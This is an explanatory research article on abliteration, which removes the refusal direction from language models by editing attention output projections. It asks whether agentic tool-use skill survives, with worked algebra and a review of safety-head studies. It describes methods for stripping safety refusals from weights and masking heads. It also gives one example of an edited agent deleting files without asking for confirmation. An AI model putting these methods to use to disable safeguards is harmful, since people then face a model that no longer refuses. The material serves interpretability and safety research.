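# Removing refusal by editing attention output projections: does agentic skill survive?

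## What does editing an attention output projection do?

Refusal is a language model's trained behaviour of declining harmful requests. Developers add it to nearly every chat model late in training, after the network has learnt to predict text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in the models they tested depends on one direction in the network's internal vector space, and that anyone with the weights can delete that direction with a little linear algebra. Practitioners call this deletion abliteration.

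The model also uses the edited matrices for everything else it does. They include the attention output projections, which are the last step in how attention lets earlier parts of a prompt influence the next word. An AI agent (a model that calls tools and carries out a task over many steps) constantly depends on this process, because the tool descriptions, instructions and results of earlier steps are all earlier in the prompt. Removing refusal by editing these projections could therefore reasonably be expected to risk damaging the agent's skill. Part of this concern can be examined with a little algebra.

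### The residual stream and what writes into it

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token. That vector is the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and then every layer adds something to it. A layer has two blocks, attention first and then an MLP (a small feed-forward network). Leaving out some details, the stream x at token i changes like this:

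x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Both lines only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points this out and treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use, unless a later block adds the negative of it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so it can carry many signals at once.

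Attention is the only block that moves information between tokens. Each attention layer contains many heads. A head first multiplies the stream at each token j by a matrix W_V to get a value vector vⱼ. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors for the current token i and the tokens before it, zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where the weights A are computed using separate matrices. Finally, it multiplies zᵢ by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream at token i.

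That last matrix is the attention output projection, called o_proj in code. It determines where in the residual stream the information gathered from earlier tokens is written, after the weights A have fixed how much each token counts. Code normally stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, W_O, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of W_O and summing. Editing W_O as a whole therefore edits every head in the layer at once. Each head works in a narrow space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so a single head can write to only a small part of the stream.

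The MLP takes one token's vector, transforms it, and writes the result back through its own output matrix. It has no access to other tokens, so an MLP at the end of a prompt can respond to something in the middle only if an attention head has first carried that information over.

### The refusal direction

The work that found the refusal direction began as an attempt to identify the particular heads and neurons that produce refusal, according to its first write-up, the blog post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024). The researchers used activation patching (copying an internal state from one run into another to see what it causes), which revealed the rough outlines of a circuit but gave little insight. So they turned from individual components to the residual stream and asked whether many different harmful prompts all push it the same way.

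The calculation is about as simple as it could be. Run the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones (Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each) and record the stream at a token just after the instruction, where the model is about to start its answer. Average each set and subtract:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Dividing by the length makes r a unit vector, so r·x measures how far an activation x extends along r. Each layer and token position gives a candidate direction, and they kept one per model after testing the candidates on separate prompts. They discarded any candidate whose removal changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. The direction that people remove has therefore passed a check for side effects, but only on short, ordinary instructions that involve no tools.

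Arditi and colleagues then ran two tests on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In the first, they removed r from the stream at every layer and every token and gave the models 100 harmful instructions. They scored the answers by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by using Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The unmodified models refused nearly all the instructions. With r removed, they refused fewer and gave more unsafe answers. In the second test, the researchers added the unnormalised difference vector at a single layer while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to give the health benefits of yoga, answering that yoga can be dangerous.

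Removing r suppresses refusal and adding it produces refusal, which is good evidence that r plays a causal part but weaker evidence about what r represents. Arditi and colleagues note that "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the underlying concept could be "harm", "danger", or something without a simple name. The finding is also not universal, since *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction that removes refusal from GPT-OSS-20B while leaving its output coherent.

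### Removing a direction

To remove r from an activation, measure how much of it is there and subtract that much:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Since r·r = 1, the result has r·x' = r·x − r·x = 0. This is directional ablation, and it happens while the model runs. The alternative is to change the weights once, in advance. Take a matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, and replace it with

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

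For any input t, this gives W't = Wt − r(r·Wt), which is the old output with its r component removed. This is called weight orthogonalisation. It's a rank-one change, meaning that W − W' is a single column times a single row.

As a three-dimensional example, let r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and suppose a head writes w = (5, 0, 2) into the stream.

- The component along r is 0.6·5 + 0.8·0 + 0·2 = 3.
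- The piece to subtract is 3r = (1.8, 2.4, 0).
- The edited write is (3.2, −2.4, 2).

As a check, 0.6·3.2 − 0.8·2.4 = 0, so the edited output has no component along r. The third entry is unchanged because r is zero there, but the second has gone from 0 to −2.4. Removing a direction can therefore affect more than refusal, because a later block that takes its input from the second entry now gets a different number, whether or not that block has anything to do with refusal.

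The subtraction also happens on every prompt, because W' contains no test for whether a request is harmful. When the model fills in a calendar entry, for example, the edit changes a head's output more the more that head writes along r, and leaves it unchanged if the head writes nothing along r.

### When the two versions agree

Arditi and colleagues treat run-time ablation and the weight edit as the same intervention, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) calls them "mathematically identical in effect". That's correct only if the edit covers *every* matrix that writes into the residual stream.

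Here is the proof. Compare a model with ablation switched on after every write to a model with every writing matrix edited. Both begin with the same vector, the embedding minus its component along r. Now suppose that they agree just before some block, with stream x and r·x = 0. The block computes the same internal vector t in both. The ablated model adds Wt and then projects:

(x + Wt) − r(r·(x + Wt)) = x + Wt − r(r·Wt) = x + W't

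The right-hand side is exactly what the edited model computes, so they also agree after the block. The new stream again has no component along r, so the same argument applies to every later block.

The first equality relied on r·x = 0. If one matrix is left unedited and its output for some prompt has a nonzero component c along r, the edited model's stream will contain c·r and the ablated model's won't, so the two models no longer match. Skipping a matrix that never writes along r is harmless, because editing it would change nothing. The only components that write to the stream are the token embedding, the positional embedding in models that have one, the attention output projections, the MLP output matrices, and any bias terms added to those outputs.

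Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, give the same derivation for attention and feed-forward blocks. Their algebra is right for each block, but because it leaves out the embedding, it doesn't quite establish equivalence for the whole stream. In practice the gap is probably small. The tokens just after an instruction are part of the chat template and identical in every prompt, so their embeddings cancel when one subtracts the harmless mean from the harmful mean. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, also searched four models for the components that matter to removing refusal, and their search didn't select the embedding in any of them.

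Architecture can also make the weight edit differ from ablation, even when every matrix is edited. Some models multiply each entry of a block's output by its own learnt factor before adding the output to the stream, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) points out that the weight edit is then incomplete. In the example, multiplying the edited write (3.2, −2.4, 2) by factors of 1, 2 and 1 gives (3.2, −4.8, 2), whose component along r is −1.92 instead of 0.

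### What an attention-only edit leaves behind

An attention-only edit applies W' = W − r(rᵀW) to the attention output projections and to no other matrix. By the proof above it can't be equivalent to directional ablation, except in a model where nothing else writes along r. It's easy to say what remains. Write e for the embedding, a for the attention outputs and m for the MLP outputs up to some layer. Then

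r·x = r·e + Σ r·a + Σ r·m

and the edit deletes the middle sum. To continue the example, let the embedding be (0.5, 0, 1) and let the MLP write (1, 2, −1). Their components along r are 0.3 and 2.2.

| | Embedding | Attention | MLP | Total along r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.3 | 3 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Attention-only edit | 0.3 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Every writing matrix edited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

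The middle row is a slight simplification because it assumes that the MLP still writes the same vector after the edit, even though its input has changed. If the MLP was responding to what attention wrote along r, its own write along r may well shrink, and refusal then loses more than attention's share. But attention also writes information about the request along thousands of other directions, which the edit leaves intact, and an MLP can use that information to write along r again. Finding out which of these happens in a given model requires measurement.

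The measurements so far suggest that a good deal remains. Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks, then pruned the set of edited blocks until dropping any more would lose the effect. In all four models, the largest single contributions to r came from attention, but the pruned sets contained two to five attention blocks and seven to nine MLPs. This doesn't rule out that editing attention alone could be enough, since the search was greedy, dropping one component at a time, and they describe the result as one workable set among several.

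Siu and colleagues found that the MLPs tended to write towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, while attention wrote towards refusal on harmful prompts and at right angles to it, or against it, on harmless ones. Suppose that on a harmless prompt attention contributes −1 along r and the MLPs contribute 2.2, for a total of 1.2. Deleting attention's share raises the total to 2.2, which is closer to refusal. This is arithmetic, not an observed result, and the MLPs may adjust. But an attention-only edit need not be a milder version of the full one, because on some prompts it could push the stream towards refusal.

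In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) attribute more of refusal to the MLPs than to attention. They converted the stream before and after each block into next-word scores and recorded how far the block shifted the odds from words that begin compliance to words that begin refusal. In each of 18 instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the net shift specific to harmful prompts was larger for MLPs than for attention. Siu and colleagues found attention doing the switching, but they measured only up to the layer from which they took r. Weng and colleagues measured through to the output, and in the typical model most of the MLPs' push towards refusal came in the last quarter of the layers. It seems quite possible that attention supplies the distinction between harmful and harmless fairly early and the late MLPs turn it into a refusal.

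An experiment from the same paper supports that reading. Weng and colleagues took attention outputs from a run on a harmful prompt and inserted them into a run on a matched harmless one. In Gemma 4 12B, refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 14 to 58 in 100. When they also held a few later MLPs to their original outputs, refusals fell back to 16, so most of attention's influence on refusal passed through those MLPs. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3.5-9B, where restoring the MLPs blocked less than a fifth of the effect on the refusal score. The experiment replaced attention's whole output, not just the part along r, so it doesn't show whether the MLPs were responding to r or to something that an attention-only edit would leave in place. Neither group reports a measurement that separates the two.

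There is also reason to doubt that the attention output projection is special to refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, call it a "write site", a place where a new contribution enters the stream, and found that a refusal direction estimated there controls refusal well. But they found an equally usable direction at the MLP output, and a working one in Falcon-Mamba, a model with no attention. Attention is one of the places from which refusal reaches the stream, and it differs from the others because it also carries context.

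The attention-only edit alters fewer matrices than the full edit, which should mean less collateral damage, but the ones it alters bring in tool descriptions and earlier turns, which should mean more. It also may not remove refusal completely. These effects can't be inferred from the size of the change, which is one direction out of thousands in each matrix, because a small change to a direction that tool use depends on could do more harm than a large change to one that it doesn't.

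### Losing a skill and changing a disposition

Suppose r is a model's refusal direction, and someone replaces W_O with W_O' throughout the model without changing any other weights. Does the model keep its agentic skill?

"Agentic skill" here means deciding when to call a tool, choosing the right one, filling in its arguments correctly, and keeping a task on course over many steps. The edit could change how an agent behaves without affecting these abilities. Suppose a model with access to a company's file system is told to clear out old logs. Before the edit it requests confirmation, but afterwards it deletes the right files straight away. A user might be furious, but the model has lost no ability, since it found the tool, gave the correct path and finished the job. The edit changed its disposition, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. If the edited model instead gives the wrong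 path, or at step nine ignores a restriction from step one, that looks like a loss of skill.

A single success rate mixes the two up, because

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt)

Refusal acts mainly on the first factor, so an edited model that declines less often can score higher on a set of tasks while being no better at any of them, or even somewhat worse. The second factor is closer to what people mean by skill, but comparing it between models can mislead, because the tasks that only the edited model attempts may be harder or more unusual than the rest. A fairer comparison uses tasks that both models attempt and that contain nothing to refuse. If the edited model succeeds less often on those tasks, refusal can't be the explanation.

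Deciding *when* to call a tool depends on both ability and inclination. A model that stops checking a database before it answers may no longer recognise that it needs the database, or it may have become more willing to answer without looking. One way to find out is to tell the model explicitly to use the tool; if it then does so correctly, it still has the ability.

Early evidence doesn't show whether agentic skill survives an edit to attention output projections alone. Arditi and colleagues found that the full edit left scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests almost unchanged, so a model can lose refusal and still reason about school mathematics. But those tests involve no tools, and the edit was not confined to attention. An agent also has to find the right line in a long prompt and act on it twenty steps later, which relies far more on the attention output projections.

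## What would it mean for refusal and agentic skill to share a pathway?

Refusing a request and calling a tool both depend on attention collecting information from earlier in the prompt, so they may share a pathway inside the model. This could mean at least four things, which lead to different expectations about what an edit will break.

- Shared heads: the attention heads that bring in the evidence for refusing also bring in what the model needs for using tools.
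- Overlapping directions: the model writes its refusal signal and its tool-use signals along directions in the residual stream that aren't at right angles.
- A shared decision: the model settles at some point whether to go ahead or hold back, and both refusals and tool calls follow from the result.
- Shared training: developers taught the model both behaviours in the same late stage of training, but in the finished model the two are separate.

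More than one of these can be true. For instance, a shared decision would probably also appear as a shared direction. But refusal and agentic skill can share heads without sharing directions, and it's easy to confuse evidence for one claim with evidence for another.

### Shared heads

Attention heads serve many tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, report that *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that two language tasks in GPT-2 Medium share 78% of their important heads. They asked whether such overlap reveals anything about the particular tasks. For six tasks, including addition and science questions, they identified the heads and MLP blocks that mattered most in each of five models, set those components' outputs to zero, and measured accuracy.

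Removing a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's, or 5.4 points more with a different method of picking the components. For individual MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points. So nearly everything looks shared at the scale of whole heads and blocks. The six tasks included neither refusal nor tool use, but if addition and science questions share this much machinery, we would learn little about refusal and tool use in particular from finding some heads that serve both.

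The results of removing whole heads are also hard to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that one head can have several functions, so removing it shows that the head matters but not which function mattered. Removal can also understate a head's role. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) notes considerable evidence that heads duplicate each other's work. If they do, a model could lose a head that it normally uses for tools and show hardly any effect.

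An attention-only edit is much narrower, because it removes only what a head writes along the refusal direction r. Suppose a head's slice of W_O has just two columns, r and a vector u at right angles to r that carries the tool signal. When the head gathers (2, 0) from earlier tokens, it writes 2r, and when it gathers (0, 3), it writes 3u. The edit replaces the first column with zeros and leaves the second alone, so it removes the refusal signal but the head still writes 3u, even though both signals pass through the same head and matrix. Li and Subramani accordingly say their results apply less directly to interventions on directions.

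Real heads have far more than two columns, and they do use different directions. *HydraHead* (2026) compared the outputs of heads within each layer of Qwen3-1.7B and found at least one pair nearly at right angles in most layers, even though all the heads in a layer share one output matrix. However, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found "general-purpose" heads that can improve performance on several translation tasks. It suggests that these heads' contributions to the residual stream share some component, but it infers this from behaviour rather than measuring the directions.

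### What the edit takes from a useful signal

Let the stream contain a useful signal, such as "this question needs the weather tool", in the form s·u, where u is a unit vector and s is the signal's strength. Let c = r·u, the cosine of the angle between u and the refusal direction. Removing the component along r turns s·u into s(u − cr). A later component that reads along u then gets

u·s(u − cr) = s(1 − c²)

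so the edit leaves 1 − c² of the signal.

| c | Angle between u and r | Signal left | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 75% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% | 81% |

Because the loss depends on the square of c, small overlaps remove very little of the signal. The table also assumes that the edited matrices wrote the whole signal. If attention wrote half of it and the MLPs wrote the other half, an attention-only edit with c = 0.5 would remove 12.5%, not 25%.

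This calculation treats the useful signal as if it were alone in the stream. In fact the stream x can have a large component along r for other reasons, and removing that component affects anything that was reading it. For a later component that reads along a vector v, the edit changes the reading from v·x to

v·x' = v·x − (v·r)(r·x)

The earlier formula is the case in which v = u and the stream contains only s·u. In general the shift can be much larger. If r·x = 20 and v·r = 0.1, the shift is −2. Suppose the reader normally gets 3 when the model needs a tool and 0 when it doesn't, and responds only to values above 1.5. After the edit it gets 1 and −2, so it never responds. This can happen even if u is orthogonal to r, in which case the table shows no loss.

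A harmless prompt can have a value of 20 along r, even though r is supposed to mark harmful prompts. This is because r is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which fixes how far apart the two groups are but not where either one sits. Ablation sets the component along r to zero rather than to its usual value on harmless prompts. If harmless prompts average 20 along r and harmful ones average 30, ablation therefore moves the harmless prompts by an average of 20, twice the distance between the groups.

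An attention-only edit removes only the part of r·x that attention wrote, so only that part counts toward the shift. If attention wrote 12 of the 20 and the MLPs keep writing the rest, the shift is −1.2. When the model needs a tool, the reader then gets 1.8, which is still enough for it to respond.

The direction a model reads a feature from matters as much as the direction it writes the feature to. A feature is any property of the text that the model tracks, such as whether the text is about dogs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives each feature one vector for writing and another for reading. One feature interferes with another to the extent that the first feature's written vector overlaps the second's reading vector. Two features' written vectors can therefore overlap heavily without the features interfering.

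For example, let r = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), so that c = 0.6 and the loss by the first formula is 36%. If the reader uses v = (0, 1.25), then v·u = 1 and v·r = 0. The edit turns u into (0, 0.8), but the reader's output is still 1.25·0.8 = 1 because v has no component along r.

A model can exploit this only to a limited extent, because more extreme cases require vectors longer than the example's reading vector, which has length 1.25. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the reading errors are small, each feature's written and reading directions must nearly coincide, and different features must lie nearly at right angles. Still, predicting damage requires v·r for the components that read the tool signal and r·x on the prompts that agents see, as well as the cosine between the refusal direction and some tool-use direction.

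### Why some overlap is likely

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store features as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed one consequence, called superposition, which is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, so with more features than that, at least one pair must overlap. Not every pair has to, as Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), so superposition alone can't establish that refusal overlaps with tool use.

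Networks can tolerate overlap because most features are absent from most text. In the simplest example from Shi and colleagues, two features f₁ and f₂, each 0 or 1, share one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens in 0.25% of texts if each occurs independently in 5%.

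How much overlap does crowding force? For d unit vectors in m dimensions, with d > m, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

a result known as the Welch bound. With 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many features, this comes to about 0.015, and an overlap of that size removes about 0.02% of a signal. Garg and colleagues also prove that the number of features a layer can hold, and later layers can read, grows exponentially with its width, provided that only a few are present at once. So a large model has plenty of room to keep refusal and tool use almost at right angles.

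Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that attention outputs effectively occupy only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream, partly because of the attention output projection. This makes overlap between refusal and agentic skill more likely under an attention-only edit, but not by much if their directions are otherwise random. Two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, and around 0.020 in 60% as many.

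But trained directions aren't random, and training could make them overlap much more than crowding does. Shi and colleagues note that features that rarely occur together can share a dimension in opposite directions with little interference. Refusing and calling a tool might be such a pair, since a model seldom does both in one reply. In the one-dimensional example, the two features have c = −1, so removing the direction deletes both. It's an open question whether any real model stores refusal and tool use this way, and the toy-model paper warns that it's "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

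The picture of one feature per direction is also a simplification. Shi and colleagues describe language models that represent days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, and a tool-use signal could likewise need several directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. That matters for the formulas above because stretching the axes of a space changes the cosines between its vectors.

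### How a small loss can grow

Both formulas describe the effect on the next reader. Later layers compute with the altered reading, and because they are nonlinear, the damage need not stay proportional to the change in that reading.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found a direction that controls refusal and lies at right angles to the usual refusal direction. By the first formula, removing either one should leave the other intact. But when they removed one while the model read harmful instructions, the other became weaker in the later layers, and the same happened in reverse. They call two directions "representationally independent" only if removing each leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer they consider, and they found pairs that come close to this. The experiment shows that a cosine of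 zero is not proof of safety, although two directions that both control refusal may well be more entangled than refusal and tool use are.

Attention can amplify a shift because it exponentiates scores to turn them into weights. Suppose a head gives the right tool description in the prompt a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 2. The weights are e³/(e³ + e²) = 73% and 27%. If the edit lowers only the right tool's score by 2, the weights swap, and the head mostly copies information about the wrong tool. If it lowers both scores by 2, the weights don't change. The effect depends on how much the component along r differs between tokens, so a tool description that mentions deleting files could be affected more than one that mentions the weather.

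Most models also rescale the stream to a standard length before each block. If the stream has length 100 and the edit removes a component of length 20, the rest has length √(100² − 20²) ≈ 98, and rescaling enlarges every other signal by about 2%. If the stream has length 25, the rest has length 15, and every other signal grows by two thirds. Later layers can also make up for some of the loss, especially if other heads supply the same information. The final loss can therefore be larger or smaller than the direct loss.

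### A shared decision

Suppose the model has one internal quantity for whether to go ahead, and it lies along r. Ablation sets that quantity to zero, not to the value for "go ahead", so removing refusal wouldn't necessarily make the model more likely to use tools.

Suppose the quantity is usually −4 on harmless requests and 6 on harmful ones, and the model refuses when it is above 1 and calls a tool only when it is below −2. After ablation, the quantity is 0 on every prompt, so the model stops refusing, but it also stops calling tools and answers from memory instead. If it instead called tools whenever the quantity was below 1, it would keep calling them on harmless requests after ablation and start calling them on harmful ones. If refusal and tool calling share a decision, an edit to it should affect both, but whether tool calls become more or less frequent depends on thresholds that nobody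 can determine from r.

Steering offers a better test than removal. If researchers add larger and larger multiples of r and the model steadily refuses more and calls fewer tools, a shared decision is a good explanation. In that case, the model should still choose the right tool and fill in the arguments correctly when it makes a call, since those tasks come after the decision. If the arguments get worse too, steering has changed something other than that decision.

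### Shared training

Arditi and colleagues note that developers fine-tune chat models both to follow instructions and to be safe, and cite studies in which further fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal. This doesn't show that refusal and other skills share a pathway, because it would also happen if they were separate in the finished model. Fine-tuning can change many weights at once, including those that refusal depends on, even when the training tasks are harmless. Editing out a direction involves no further training, so a common origin in fine-tuning gives no reason to expect the edit to damage tool use.

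### What each claim predicts

The table lists each claim separately. "MLP edit" means orthogonalising the weights of the MLP output matrices only, and the last column covers removing the heads that write most strongly along r.

| | Attention-only edit | MLP edit | Removing whole heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared heads, separate directions | Little direct damage to tool use | Little direct damage to tool use | Refusal and tool use both suffer |
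| Overlapping directions | Damage grows with what attention writes along r | Damage grows with what the MLPs write along r | Damage from the drop in r·x, and more if these heads also write tool signals |
| A shared decision | Refusals and the choice to call tools both change if attention feeds the decision; arguments stay correct | The same, if the MLPs feed it | The same, if the removed heads feed it |
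| Shared training only | No more damage than from a random direction | No more damage than from a random direction | No more damage than from random heads |

Testing these predictions requires the comparisons in the last row, because any edit may do some harm. Li and Subramani used such a control, removing random components of the same number and type. The test also requires checking that the edit worked. If an attention-only edit leaves both tool use and refusal intact, the directions could be either overlapping or separate, since the MLPs may still be writing enough along r to support both.

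## Which layers and components carry refusal?

An attention-only edit can remove only what attention writes along the refusal direction r, so its effect depends on where in the network refusal comes from. Researchers have used several methods to locate the source, and some of their results seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

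### How researchers localise refusal

The simplest method is a layer sweep. Researchers take the refusal direction at one layer, remove it from the residual stream there, count how many harmful requests the model now answers, and repeat this for every layer. Siu and colleagues used a sweep to choose the layer at which to study refusal in each of their four models.

The layer where a sweep finds removal works best may not be the layer where the signal originates, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote. Suppose a head in layer 3 writes 5 along r, and a block in layer 20 turns that into a refusal. Removing the component anywhere between the two prevents the refusal, so the sweep shows a long plateau and doesn't identify layer 3 as the source. Something similar seems to happen in real models. In Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-4B, Siu and colleagues found an attention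 block seven to ten layers before the chosen layer that contributed more to r than many closer blocks.

Direct attribution measures how much each head and each MLP writes along r, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum and its projection onto r splits exactly into these contributions. Researchers compute the contributions on harmful and harmless prompts and rank the components by the difference. A variant replaces r with the direction that separates refusal words from answer words at the model's output. Both versions count only what a component writes itself. If head A writes a signal that makes heads B and C write 4 each along r, A's score does not include that effect.

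In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found a head of this kind in Qwen3-8B using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they touched on a politically sensitive topic. Direct attribution ranked the head 149th of 1,152 on a first set of 24 pairs and 292nd on a larger set of 120, but activation patching showed that it was important. Frank copied the head's output from the neutral prompt into the sensitive one to test whether that output is necessary, then copied in the other direction to test whether it can shift the model by itself. Of the ten heads tested this way, this one had the strongest combined effect. Frank calls it a gate and uses the term "amplifiers" for the later heads that strengthen its signal.

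The patching effects were small, at 1.1% of the gap between the two prompts in one direction and 0.3% in the other, although none of 10,000 random comparisons matched their combined size. Frank also patched only heads that had passed an earlier screen, which could have missed a more important head. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reviews earlier work in which patching results changed with the choice of prompts and the measure of success. In some cases, a patch changed the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

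The last method is to set a head's output to zero and see what the model can no longer do. If refusals stop and everything else still works, refusal depended on that head. If refusals continue, the result is much harder to interpret, because the head may have nothing to do with refusal, other heads may supply the same signal, or later layers may have adjusted to the loss.

### Do a few attention heads control refusal?

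Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that refusal depends on a small share of attention heads. In four chat models, they measured how much each head wrote along r at the last token for each of 50 harmful prompts, then masked the highest-scoring heads while the model answered. Masking a moderate number of heads greatly increased the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 judged harmful. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused a request when intact but complied when 50 of its 1,024 heads were masked.

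Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found almost the opposite. They zeroed the 5, 10, 15 and 20 top-ranked heads in three models and gave each model 50 harmful prompts. With 20 heads zeroed, Mistral 7B lost one of its 39 refusals, Llama-3-8B lost one of 49, and Gemma 2 9B lost none of 50. Zeroing 20 random heads changed no refusals.

Both studies include Llama-3-8B, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. The ranking methods are a more likely one. Srivastava and Panda ranked heads by how much they attended to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) while the model generated its answer. That score doesn't measure what a head outputs. A head can attend to the system prompt for reasons unrelated to safety, and heads often attend to the first tokens of a text when nothing else is relevant to them. In Llama-3-8B, nine of the top 20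 heads were in the first layer, where the only input is token embeddings, which carry little information about what a request means as a whole. The experiment shows that the model can refuse without these heads, but it doesn't rule out that another small group of heads controls refusal.

Huang and colleagues' score is more closely tied to refusal, but it also has problems. It uses the absolute size of what a head writes along r, so a head that pushes against refusal ranks as high as one that pushes equally hard for it. The score is also computed only on harmful prompts, so a head that writes the same amount along r on every prompt can rank highly without helping to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Huang and colleagues also ranked the heads separately for each prompt, whereas Srivastava and Panda used one list per model. A mask fitted to each prompt should be more effective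 than a fixed one.

The choice of ranking probably also explains why the studies disagree about layers. Huang and colleagues found safety heads mostly in the middle and upper layers, and note that an earlier study had found them mainly in early layers. A head in an early layer can start the process that leads to refusal without writing along r, because r is taken from the residual stream at a later layer. Ranking heads by r would miss such a head, but ranking them by the effect of removing them might not.

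The number of heads matters as well, since 50 is far more than 20. Frank tested groups of different sizes in Phi-4-mini, and human annotators labelled 33 answers to harmful requests in each condition:

| Heads suppressed | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate head | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in one other layer | 30 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |
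| Ten top-ranked heads across layers | 8 |

So a small group of heads can have a large effect on refusal in this model, provided the heads span several layers. The choice of heads also matters, because the ten heads had more effect than the 26. But the result may not carry over to other models. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing a comparable set lowered refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30.

### Redundancy and self-repair

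Srivastava and Panda explain their result by saying that the rest of the network compensates for the missing heads. This could mean redundancy, where the other components were already writing enough to cause a refusal, or self-repair, where later components write more in response to the loss.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along r is above 4, and ten heads each write 1.

- With five heads zeroed, the total is 5 and the model still refuses. With seven zeroed, it's 3 and refusal stops. This is redundancy, and no head changed what it wrote.
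- If the three surviving heads instead rise from 1 to 1.5, the total is 4.5 and the model refuses even with seven heads gone. This is self-repair.

Frank's Phi-4-mini results look like the first case, since removing one head had little effect and removing ten had a large one. But counting refusals can't rule out self-repair. That requires measuring what the later components write before and after the removal. Srivastava and Panda didn't measure this, so their explanation remains a guess.

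Frank did make this measurement for a few later heads, and most of them changed in the opposite way from self-repair. With the gate head knocked out, five of the six later heads tested in Qwen3-8B pushed *less* towards refusal, as did three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma 2 2B, so these heads depended on the gate. MLPs or other heads could still have made up part of the loss. Self-repair does occur in language models, and Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) name it as a limitation of their own ablations in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. But different rankings, different numbers of heads and ordinary redundancy would be enough to explain the conflict between the two head studies without self-repair.

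Redundancy seems to vary between models. Siu and colleagues found a set of attention and MLP blocks from which removing r was enough to suppress refusal, then removed it only from the blocks *outside* that set. The attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer) was 1.6% in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3% in Phi-4-mini, but 18% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 35% in Qwen3-4B. The last two models seem to have a partial backup.

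An attention-only edit removes the refusal direction r from the output of every head at once, so backup heads that write along r can't preserve refusal. MLPs still can, if they already write enough along r or start to write more after the edit. An experiment that zeroes 20 heads doesn't test either possibility.

### What do "safety heads" do?

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for safety heads in models that take images as well as text. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on each head's output to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. When they used 10% of their data for training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for over half of all heads. Information about harm is therefore widespread in these models, and finding it in a head is very weak evidence that the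 head helps to produce refusals.

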